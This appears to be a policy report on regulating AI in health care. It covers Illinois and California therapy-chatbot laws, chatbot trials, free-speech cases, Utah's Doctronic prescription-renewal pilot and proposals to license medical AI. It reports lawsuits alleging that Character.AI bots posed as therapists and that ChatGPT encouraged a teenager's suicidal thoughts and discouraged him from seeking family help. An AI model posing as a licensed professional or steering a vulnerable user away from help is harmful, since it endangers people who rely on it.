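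Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), let software give a patient a standard questionnaire and pass the score to a professional, as long as the software drew no conclusions from it. The bill also did two things that the Illinois act does not do:

- It let an AI system talk with patients therapeutically if the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared it for that use and it complied with federal privacy law. The product could therefore qualify on its own merits, without a therapist approving what it told patients.
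- It divided responsibility between therapists and their employers. An employer that required an AI tool had to make sure that its use was legal, and a therapist could not face discipline for a fault in the tool that she had no power to fix.

The FDA exception might have helped few products at first. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot with about 1.5 million users, closed its consumer app in 2025. The Assembly committee attributes the closure partly to the FDA's requirements and partly to competition from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which had never sought approval as therapy.

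The veto leaves California with its title rule and its older practice acts, which forbid practicing psychology without a license. If the doctors and hospitals were right about those acts, the state already bans AI therapy but has not tried to enforce the ban against a general chatbot.

### A chatbot that never calls itself therapy

Suppose two people type the same sentence, saying they feel worthless and cannot sleep, and receive the same reply. One is using an app that its maker sells as a treatment for depression, the other a general assistant that also writes code and plans holidays. The Illinois act very likely forbids the app and probably allows the assistant, because it defines therapy as a service "provided to" improve mental health. Those words seem to refer to the provider's purpose, and the maker of a general assistant has many purposes. Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed"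 makes nearly the same distinction.

The Illinois act's definition of therapeutic communication covers only conversations in "a clinical or professional setting", which hardly describes someone using a phone at home. A prosecutor could still try to apply it to general chatbots, because its list of examples includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, which these chatbots do constantly.

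The purpose test also gives companies a bad incentive. A company begins to look like a provider of mental health services if it studies how distressed people use its assistant, hires psychologists and trains the model to respond better, but not if it ignores the problem. If a regulator treated careful training as evidence of purpose, the act would discourage the work that might make these conversations safer.

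Much of the use of chatbots for psychological support is probably unregulated. The California committee cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents with mental health difficulties had used a chatbot this way, and most of those users found it helpful.

The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some apps had responded to the first bans by blocking users in those states, while others were waiting for legal clarity. Ash, an app built for therapy, told people in Illinois that the law had banned it while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. Earkick stopped describing its chatbot as a counselor and began calling it a tool for self-care. A new label would satisfy a law that only protects titles, but Illinois restricts the practice of therapy, so whether Earkick's change was enough depends on how the state reads the act.

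Some states have avoided the boundary by regulating what a chatbot does in a crisis, whatever its purpose. Moen counts twelve laws in eleven states that cover companion chatbots, which keep up a human-like relationship with the user. These laws require a notice that the user is talking to AI and a procedure for referring anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California's version lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Like the midwifery licenses, these requirements target a known danger without trying to define a whole occupation, but they are neither title rules nor practice restrictions.

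### What trials of therapy chatbots have found

The first well-known trial tested Woebot in 2017, when the chatbot still gave prewritten replies. Seventy college students used either Woebot or an electronic book about depression for two weeks. Depression fell more in the Woebot group, with an effect size of about 0.44. An effect size is the difference between groups in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Anxiety fell in both groups, although the California committee credits Woebot with reducing it.

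Researchers at Dartmouth College published a stronger result in 2025. Their chatbot, Therabot, generates its own replies and draws on cognitive behavioral therapy, a standard treatment that helps people change harmful patterns of thought. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list. The reported effect sizes were roughly 0.85 to 0.9 for depression, 0.8 for anxiety and 0.6 to 0.8 for concerns about eating and weight.

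Waiting-list trials tend to overstate a treatment's benefits, because people on the list know that they are getting nothing. Such trials also can't show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist. But comparing a chatbot with no treatment is right for a person who cannot find or afford a therapist, since those are roughly that person's options. The more serious problem is that staff monitored Therabot's conversations and stepped in when a user seemed to be at risk or the chatbot answered badly. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with human backup, which many commercial apps lack, and Illinois forbids therapy by chatbots with or without it.

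The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives a more modest figure for chatbots, about half the effect of ordinary cognitive behavioral therapy. Its source is a blog about building software products, so the figure deserves little weight. The committee also cites an evaluation of Wysa, a chatbot that health workers used between sessions with human therapists. Those who used Wysa's tools were three times as likely to complete their sessions. The evaluation was not a randomized trial, and people who were keen to finish may also have been keener to use the tools.

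None of these trials was large enough to detect rare but serious harm. If 100 people use a chatbot and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 150 people harmed if a service had as many users as Woebot did.

### Weighing the harm against the shortage

The best-known allegations of harm are in lawsuits, and the committee describes three brought by the families of teenagers. Two concern characters on Character.AI that allegedly posed as therapists or psychologists. In the third, the family of Adam Raine, who was 16, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from asking his family for help. Lawsuits cannot show how common such conversations are. None of the products was built for therapy. The Illinois ban would cover characters that pose as therapists or psychologists,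 as a title law would, but it might not cover ChatGPT.

Chatbots built for patients can also give harmful advice. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after users reported that it had given them advice on losing weight. In a survey that the committee cites, half of the psychiatrists and more than 70 percent of the counselors worried that AI would harm mental health overall. These clinicians know the patients well, but AI could also compete with them for work.

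The shortage of therapists is an argument against these bans. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, acknowledges that nearly one-third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Padilla wrote SB 903, so he had no reason to exaggerate the shortage. Nationally, nearly half of adults with mental health needs report obstacles such as cost, stigma or a lack of services, according to the committee. A ban on therapy apps doesn't give these people a therapist, so some will go without help and others will turn to a general chatbot that nobody has tested as a treatment.

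This makes a complete ban hard to justify for adults with mild or moderate depression. Illinois gives up a benefit that at least one decent trial supports, and its ban does not cover many of the riskiest conversations. The case is stronger for children and for people in crisis, who are less able to judge a chatbot's advice and may not survive a mistake. SB 903's exception for products with federal approval fits this evidence better than the Illinois act, if companies can realistically get that approval.

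### Free speech and work that consists of words

Talk therapy, unlike surgery, consists mostly of listening and speaking. A law about who may provide it therefore also regulates speech, and the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution limits such laws. Three cases show where those limits may lie.

The Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* on March 31, 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado, challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning treatment intended to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the ban discriminated based on viewpoint as Colorado applied it to Chiles's talk therapy. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court told the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail. Strict scrutiny requires a state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling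 interest.

The Court rejected Colorado's argument that it was regulating professional conduct and burdened speech only incidentally (Haynes Boone, *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law*, 2026). Florida had won with much the same argument when a health coach challenged its dietetics license in 2022. Florida's rule differs from Colorado's because it restricts who may give paid dietary advice but not which diet they recommend. The majority in *Chiles* also called the question before it "a narrow one" (Mauler and Osorio, *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*, 2026).

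In 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an ordinary licensing rule in New Jersey that requires doctors in other states to get a New Jersey license before they consult patients there by video or telephone. These consultations also consist largely of words, but the court found that the requirement belongs to a centuries-old tradition of regulating medical practice and does not trigger strict scrutiny, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*.

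The third case began when Mats Järlström's wife got a red-light camera ticket in Oregon. Järlström, who has a Swedish degree in electrical engineering, worked out that the standard formula for timing yellow lights was unfair to drivers making turns. He wrote to the state's engineering board about it and described himself as an engineer. The board fined him $500 for practicing engineering without a license and for using the title. In 2018 a federal judge struck down the state's restriction on the word "engineer" for everyone, because many people can truthfully use it without a license, but Oregon could still reserve "professional engineer". The judge also stopped the board from applying its practice law to Järlström's unpaid comments on traffic lights, but left that law in force for commercial work.

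Oregon's title protection appears to have done worse than its practice restriction because the state had reserved an ordinary word. States that reserved "interior designer" lost for a similar reason. A rule against claiming a license the speaker doesn't hold is much easier to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial claims. AB 489 mostly forbids claims of this kind.

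The Illinois act is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Because it bars AI from giving therapy of any sort, it does not favor one viewpoint and probably falls outside the specific holding in *Chiles*. Illinois could also argue that its act, like New Jersey's rule, decides who may treat patients. But a doctor in another state can apply for a New Jersey license, while no AI system can ever qualify in Illinois. A company could also argue that the act depends on the content of speech, because the same chatbot may discuss cooking but not depression. *The First Amendment in Therapy* notes in its account of *Chiles* that laws targeting content are presumptively unconstitutional. Courts may first have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech, which the mother's suit against Character.AI left open.

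When the work consists of words, a narrow rule on titles is safer in court than a restriction on practice. But the rule has to stay narrow. Tennessee forbids companies to claim that their AI is a qualified mental health professional or that it "is able to act as" one. The first claim will remain false for as long as only humans can qualify, but the second could become true. Tennessee would then be punishing an accurate statement, as Oregon did when it fined Järlström for calling himself an engineer.

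## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI

Whereas Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, Utah let the company Doctronic start using an AI system in January 2026 to renew prescriptions, a task that Utah law reserves for doctors and certain other licensed professionals. The state left that law in place but agreed not to enforce it against Doctronic for a year.

The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign. In Doctronic's case, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

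### What the state waived

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft. The licensing division promises to take no action over unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI renews a prescription, as long as the company follows the agreement. Ordinary law still applies to Doctronic's other services. The company needs the AI office's written consent to transfer the waiver, so a buyer in a bankruptcy like Character.AI's would not automatically acquire it.

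A second waiver protects the licensed physician whose name appears on each renewal. The division will not discipline that physician merely for being the named prescriber, provided that he relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the waiver. A patient who sees a doctor's name on a prescription would probably assume that the doctor could lose his license over a careless renewal.

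Patients keep their right to sue, and Utah cannot waive federal law. As of July 2026, the FDA had not authorized any AI chatbot, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

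### How a patient renews a prescription

The original drug list has 192 entries. Most treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, though the list also includes birth control and even melatonin. It leaves out controlled substances and injections. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. A renewal involves five steps:

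1. The patient opens an account, acknowledges that she is dealing with AI and proves her identity through an outside service.
2. She uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label, and the system matches the name on it to hers.
3. The system checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription.
4. It asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
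5. It approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

Patients can ask for a human physician at any point. Pharmacists know which renewals come from the AI and can send them back to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals, patients have to see a clinician in person or by video.

Doctronic does not alert a patient's own doctor when it renews a prescription. It leaves patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although it reports renewals to Surescripts, where a doctor's record system can find them.

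### How physician review falls away

The agreement plans to reduce human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10 percent of renewals each month |

The AI office has since lengthened the first phase by requiring 250 renewals in each group of drugs before that group can move to phase 2. If these groups are the nine classes in the drug list, the minimum for the whole list has risen to 2,250. This is an improvement because hundreds of successful renewals of allergy pills are weak evidence of how well the AI will handle blood thinners.

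The AI office must also approve the move to phase 2. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. What phase 2 will involve is somewhat unclear, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10 percent of cases.

Like the trials of therapy chatbots, the early phases are too small to rule out rare harm. If none of the first 250 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. After 1,250 patients with no serious harm, it could still be as high as about 0.24 percent, which is high for a routine renewal.

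The system can also change between phases. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests where it has been too cautious. The agreement does not require Doctronic to repeat phase 1 after such a change, so patients might later use a different version from the one physicians checked in advance. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned that vendors may change a tool without the scrutiny it first received, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

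### Insurance and reporting

Company officials told Medical Economics (2026) that Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI. The agreement signed in October 2025 has no insurance clause, but the AI office now says that companies in the program must carry such insurance or self-insure.

Doctronic's terms of service, however, said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. An insurance policy is worth little to a patient if a court enforces terms like these. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for AI renewals, reasoning that Doctronic was exercising the kind of judgment that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims.

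Every month, Doctronic must report how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about, along with a random sample of cases with names removed. It must also report any harm from a renewal that it learns about, but a patient hospitalized with internal bleeding may never tell Doctronic.

### Results from the first five months

In May, Utah published results from the trial's first five months. Doctronic's own physicians had reviewed the cases. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of them, and the first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. For 97 percent of the recommended renewals, at least one physician approved.

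Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 720 and refer 280 to a physician. The first reviewer would approve about 655 of the 720, the second would approve another 43, and neither would approve the remaining 22 or so. Physicians thought that 31 percent of the cases the AI referred, or about 87 of the 280, had not needed a human.

The AI office told the medical board that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, according to the State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*. But the review counted a renewal as sound if either of two doctors approved it, which inflates the system's results, and the reviewers worked for the company. The office has started an independent evaluation.

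A more basic limit of these figures is that the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI failed to uncover it, the reviewer would not know about it either, and the case would count as agreement. Finding such errors would require comparing the AI's decisions with full medical records or following the patients afterward.

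About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where its system disagreed with physicians, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found some vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

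The possible benefit is large. The AI office cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed, and that 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Faster renewals can help only some of these people. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who cannot afford the drug.

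Utah had even less evidence when it approved the pilot. Doctronic relied mainly on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits by its own scientists. The AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 percent of the visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Renewing a drug that someone has taken for years is a different task. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

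### The medical board's letter

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter asking the state to suspend the program immediately, pending further discussion. Eight physicians and three physician assistants signed it, making up 11 of the board's 14 members. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on the wrong treatment for years. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The proposal attached to the agreement included a promise to share results with the board, but evidently nobody consulted the board before the launch.

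Speaking only for himself, the board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that the drug list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said he often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months.

The state refused the board's request the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. They responded to the board's warning against "financial motivations" by saying that the state had no stake in any company's success. They also offered to share data and to consult the board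 on future pilots. Doctronic said it remained focused on expanding access to routine care safely, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

The state nevertheless made some concessions. In its May memorandum, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the trial and asking patients who take blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal. It has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. But it decided against requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical records, because this would exclude many people without a regular doctor. Doctronic would instead recommend that patients share their records or have a free video visit, and patients could decline both.

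The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office, which has asked for help with about 40 new proposals. Doctronic's original term ended in October 2026, and the office does not appear to have announced whether it extended the pilot.

### Protecting patients or protecting doctors' work

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes the licensing of medical AI, told Perrone that resistance to it comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. The board said it was protecting patients. Its request to suspend the program fits both explanations, so deciding between them requires other evidence.

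The board had less of a financial motive than North Carolina's dentists did, because renewals are largely a chore. Doctronic said in its proposal that they contribute to burnout. But some doctors charge for a visit before renewing a prescription, and Oskowitz hopes to move on to ordering tests and interpreting the results. A board that cared about its members' income might reasonably worry about that.

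The safety concerns were largely justified. In May, the AI office acknowledged that missing records matter most in treating chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for. It had said that no drug on the list needed routine laboratory tests, but it now wanted current test results for patients on blood thinners. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group whose members do not earn their living from prescribing, also supported the call to suspend the trial. A similar letter of concern from the American College of Physicians (2026) is weaker evidence, because that group represents doctors.

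The board's case looks weaker when one compares the AI with how people already renew prescriptions. Utah lets a pharmacist give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and in ordinary clinics a colleague may approve a queue of requests after a quick look. The board's letter mentions none of this and describes a careful reassessment that many patients never get. The comparison isn't exact, as the AI office admitted, since a pharmacist can see the customer and may know her history.

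Later events also count somewhat against the economic explanation. By October, Utah had authorized Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for mild and moderate acne, which takes over more of a doctor's job than a renewal does. A medical board intent on guarding its members' work should have fought this harder, but *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the company worked with the board before launching. However, this account comes from the company, and the board had no power to veto the pilot anyway.

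On balance, the evidence suggests that the board objected out of concern for patients rather than income. But a desire for a say in who practices medicine would explain its objections at least as well. Smith told Perrone that the state's message had been "no, you don't have a say in it", and relations seem to have improved once the board got a say. If independent evaluators find the renewals safe, whether the board keeps objecting will be a better test of its motives.

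### A license in all but name

Utah's AI office, which is outside the medical profession, granted one company, Doctronic, an exception to a practice restriction for one task. Bressman told Perrone that Utah had in effect licensed a machine to practice medicine, "whether or not we want to call it that". The office denies that it licenses companies to practice.

The waiver resembles a license in some ways. The drug list works as a scope of practice, the phases set the level of supervision, and the permission expires unless the state renews it. But a doctor earns a license by meeting a standard that applies to everyone, and the state normally needs a reason to take it away. Doctronic took no examination, and the AI office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. This gives the state more control over Doctronic than over a doctor, and it makes the permission depend heavily on one office's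 judgment.

That office has no medical practice to protect, so it avoids the conflict of interest that troubled the Supreme Court in the dental case. But it has a different conflict, because its official aims include fostering innovation, it chose the companies, and its program looks better if their products work. In July, Perrone reported that the five AI specialists overseeing the renewals included no doctors. Practitioners had reviewed the plan, but Doctronic wrote the safety protocol itself. The office now also sends new proposals to outside evaluators, which should help.

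A waiver for one company also limits competition, because a rival with an equally good system remains barred until it negotiates its own waiver. Utah has since approved Legion Health to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs and August AI to handle routine renewals, though August AI had not started by early October.

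## Proposals to license medical AI as clinicians are licensed

Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 would replace one-off agreements like Utah's with a license that any medical AI could earn by passing tests and working under supervision. Two come from academics, including Eric Bressman, the physician who criticized Utah's pilot. The third is a model bill that the Cicero Institute wrote for state legislatures.

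### Medical AI as a device

The FDA already regulates some software that diagnoses or treats patients, as a kind of medical device. The manufacturer names a specific use, such as flagging high-risk lung lesions, and often has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools under this system, mostly for narrow tasks, according to Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. Hospitals and clinics seem to use few of them, as Trang (2025) reports in *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?*

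General language models fit the FDA's approval system badly. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarizes the reasons Bressman and colleagues give. The FDA's guidance assumes a single review of a fixed product, but developers keep changing their models. Approval covers a stated use, but the same model can interpret a scan, choose a dose and counsel a patient. The system also assumes one manufacturer, but one company may build a model, another adapt it and a third add plug-ins.

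Much medical AI avoids the FDA's review altogether. A 2016 law exempts software that supports a clinician's decision without making it, and nearly all AI platforms put themselves in this category, according to a Medscape article that Awesome Capital (2026) reposts as *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?*

Device approval has worked for at least one AI system that makes a diagnosis by itself. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The trial behind that decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. IDx-DR detected the disease in 87 percent of those who had it and cleared 91 percent of those who did not. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* describes this kind of screening as a pioneering precedent for regulation, liability and payment.

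One trial could establish whether IDx-DR works because it answers one question about one kind of picture. Primary care involves thousands of different complaints, and no trial of a reasonable size could cover them all. This is a good reason for close oversight after a product's release, which Bressman told Medscape is not the FDA's strength. The alternative is to reform the device system. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Delivery* (2023) recommends new voluntary pathways for software and advises against licensing products that practice independently. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, has also called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI.

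### The three designs

Bressman and colleagues modeled their license on those of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under supervision. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reproduces their plan, which has roughly five steps:

1. The developer applies for a license for its base model, the general system on which products run. The license lists what the model may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy.
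2. The model takes tests of the competences it needs for this work.
3. It practices under supervision in accredited health systems, in what the plan calls a residency.
4. Each hospital that wants to use the model decides which of the licensed functions to allow, and can switch it off.
5. The model retakes updated tests every year. A board handles complaints and can demand a fix, put the model on probation, or suspend or revoke its license.

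In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a license for AI that decides on a patient's care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman told Penn LDI that the AI would first have to match or beat the median score of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then see a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a license for a defined scope in a particular setting, and would have to renew the license every year or two.

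The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) gives the license to a company, whether or not it built the model. Each license has a class and a level of autonomy.

| Part of the license | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Class A | Clinical services that do not rely on FDA clearance |
| Class B | Services whose software the FDA has cleared or approved |
| Class C | Therapy, coaching or monitoring, without diagnosis |
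| Level L0 | Services that need no license but choose to get one, for example to bill for their work |
| Level L1 | Advice on critical or urgent conditions |
| Level L2 | AI that acts while a clinician supervises |
| Level L3 | AI that acts alone |

AI that only advises people on prevention or on chronic and non-critical conditions needs no license, so a chatbot that discusses a user's back pain would probably be exempt.

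The director of the state's licensing division has 90 days to decide on a complete application. If the director misses the deadline, the company gets a provisional license for up to 90 days, provided it swears that it meets the minimum requirements. All new licenses are provisional, normally for at least two years, and the company then has to show that its AI performs at least as well as human clinicians.

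In January, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act* (2026) gave an independent board of eleven members the power to grant licenses. The institute's August text reduces the board to nine members, who mostly advise the director. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) circulates model bills among conservative state legislators. Its draft *Clinical AI Services Act* closely follows the August text, including its smaller, mostly advisory board. ALEC posts such drafts for its members to debate and does not appear to have adopted this one.

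### An AI system in a rural clinic

Bergman's example is an AI system providing primary care in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The three designs would treat it quite differently.

Under Bressman and colleagues' plan, the system would be fully licensed before a clinic began using it. Its residency would take place elsewhere, probably in a large health system with expertise in AI, and the license would be valid in every clinic in the country. But the plan relies on local committees to decide what the system may do on site and to monitor the results, and a clinic without doctors is unlikely to have such a committee.

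The model might also do worse in the clinic than it did in its residency. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a warning against trusting a vendor's own figures. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found that the tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis at a Michigan hospital system. Clinics can also fail to make good use of a sound model. According to DiMe, a digital medicine society, about 60 percent of clinical AI pilots never lead to lasting use, and the model's performance is rarely the only reason.

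Bergman and his co-authors avoid much of this problem by supervising the AI in the clinic, where reviewers can see how it does with local patients. But this clinic is short of people who could do the reviewing. Reviewers could work remotely, but each clinic would still need its own set of reviews. If the supervised period took 500 cases, for example, a hundred clinics would need 50,000 reviews, while Bressman's residency would need only one set of 500.

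Bergman suggests that the first license might let the AI take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. A patient who had run out of blood pressure pills would still have to wait for a clinician. Bergman also says that only AI working with little or no supervision can close a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, and that helping existing clinicians work faster cannot. His first license would therefore do little about the shortage until the AI earned a wider scope.

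The Cicero Institute's act could get the AI to patients soonest. With a provisional license at level L3, it could order tests and prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances. The director may require physicians to review its early cases or cap the number of patients, but the cap does not apply to consenting patients who live in an area with an official shortage of health professionals, if a physician attests to it. A director who set the cap at 200 patients could hardly enforce it in a rural clinic, where most patients would probably qualify for the exception.

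This exception gives the least-tested systems to people who have few doctors to catch a mistake, though these people might otherwise get no care. The act would be safer if the director could cap the number of shortage-area patients as well until the first results came in.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the license | A base model | An AI system in one setting | A company |
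| Test before supervised work | New tests for each competence | Human medical exams | Benchmarks set by the director |
| Where supervision happens | Accredited health systems | The clinic | Wherever the company operates, if the director requires it |
| Prescribing in the clinic | If the license allows it | Not without a clinician at first | Yes, except controlled substances |

The clinic would also need to get paid. The Cicero Institute's act stops private insurers from refusing to cover a service just because a licensed AI provided it. But states could not claim federal Medicaid money for the AI's work until the federal government agreed. For a clinic that mostly treats poor patients, this limit may matter more than the license.

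### Exam scores and real patients

Bergman's threshold is stricter than the one for doctors, who only have to pass the medical licensing exam. About half of them score below the median. But the threshold is still easy for AI to meet, since language models were getting nearly perfect scores on such exams by 2025.

Whoever writes an exam question has already picked out the facts that matter, which is part of a doctor's work. Patients may forget a symptom or not know that it is important. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured the effect of this difference. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person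 to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than people without one. Users left out symptoms, and they often failed to pick out the right condition when a model suggested it. Of two users who described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

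Bean and colleagues also had another AI play the patient, but these simulations did not predict how badly conversations with real people would go. A licensing exam with simulated patients could therefore pass a system that fails with the public.

The study is limited evidence about a licensed system. Its participants were not ill, and its models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, which may ask better questions. A licensed AI would also make the decision itself, so the patient would not have to pick the right answer from a list, though the AI would still depend on what the patient told it.

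Newer studies with real patients are more encouraging. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic*, a 2026 paper by researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, describes how a system called AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text before their appointments. Supervisors watched the conversations and never had to stop one for safety reasons. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent of cases. But every patient then saw a doctor, so the study does not show what would have happened to patients with a missed diagnosis if they had relied on AMIE alone.

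A much larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), tested AI as an assistant to clinicians and examined 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with a tool that checked their work made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. This is good evidence for giving clinicians such a tool, but it provides little evidence about how AI would perform in a clinic without clinicians.

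Emanuel thinks AI will soon do better alone. In August 2026 he and several co-authors, two of whom have financial interests in AI, predicted that autonomous AI would be ready for some medical tasks by 2030. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies behind it did not involve real-world medicine. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel agreed that AI needs more testing in real clinics, and said that the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment tends to hold back such testing.

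If he is right, developers need evidence to get permission but need permission to gather the evidence. A supervised license could solve this problem, which seems a better argument for these proposals than any exam score. The exam is still useful as a cheap first screen, as long as nobody treats it as proof of competence. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident who studies AI ethics, told Medscape that AI needs its own tests because a model can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another. Bressman and colleagues' plan includes new exams designed for AI.

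The Cicero Institute's standard requires AI to do at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider", which is hard to apply because, as Emanuel points out, nobody knows how often doctors misdiagnose patients. A director would have to guess or first measure how well human clinicians perform in the same kind of clinic.

### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose the AI in the rural clinic tells a man with chest pain that he has indigestion, and he dies of a heart attack. Under Bressman and colleagues' plan, liability depends on how much autonomy the AI had. A clinician has to supervise high-risk functions, and that clinician and the clinic are liable for them. The developer is liable for lower-risk functions that the AI performs on its own. Diagnosing chest pain is a high-risk function, so the man's family would probably have to sue the clinic and the supervising clinician.

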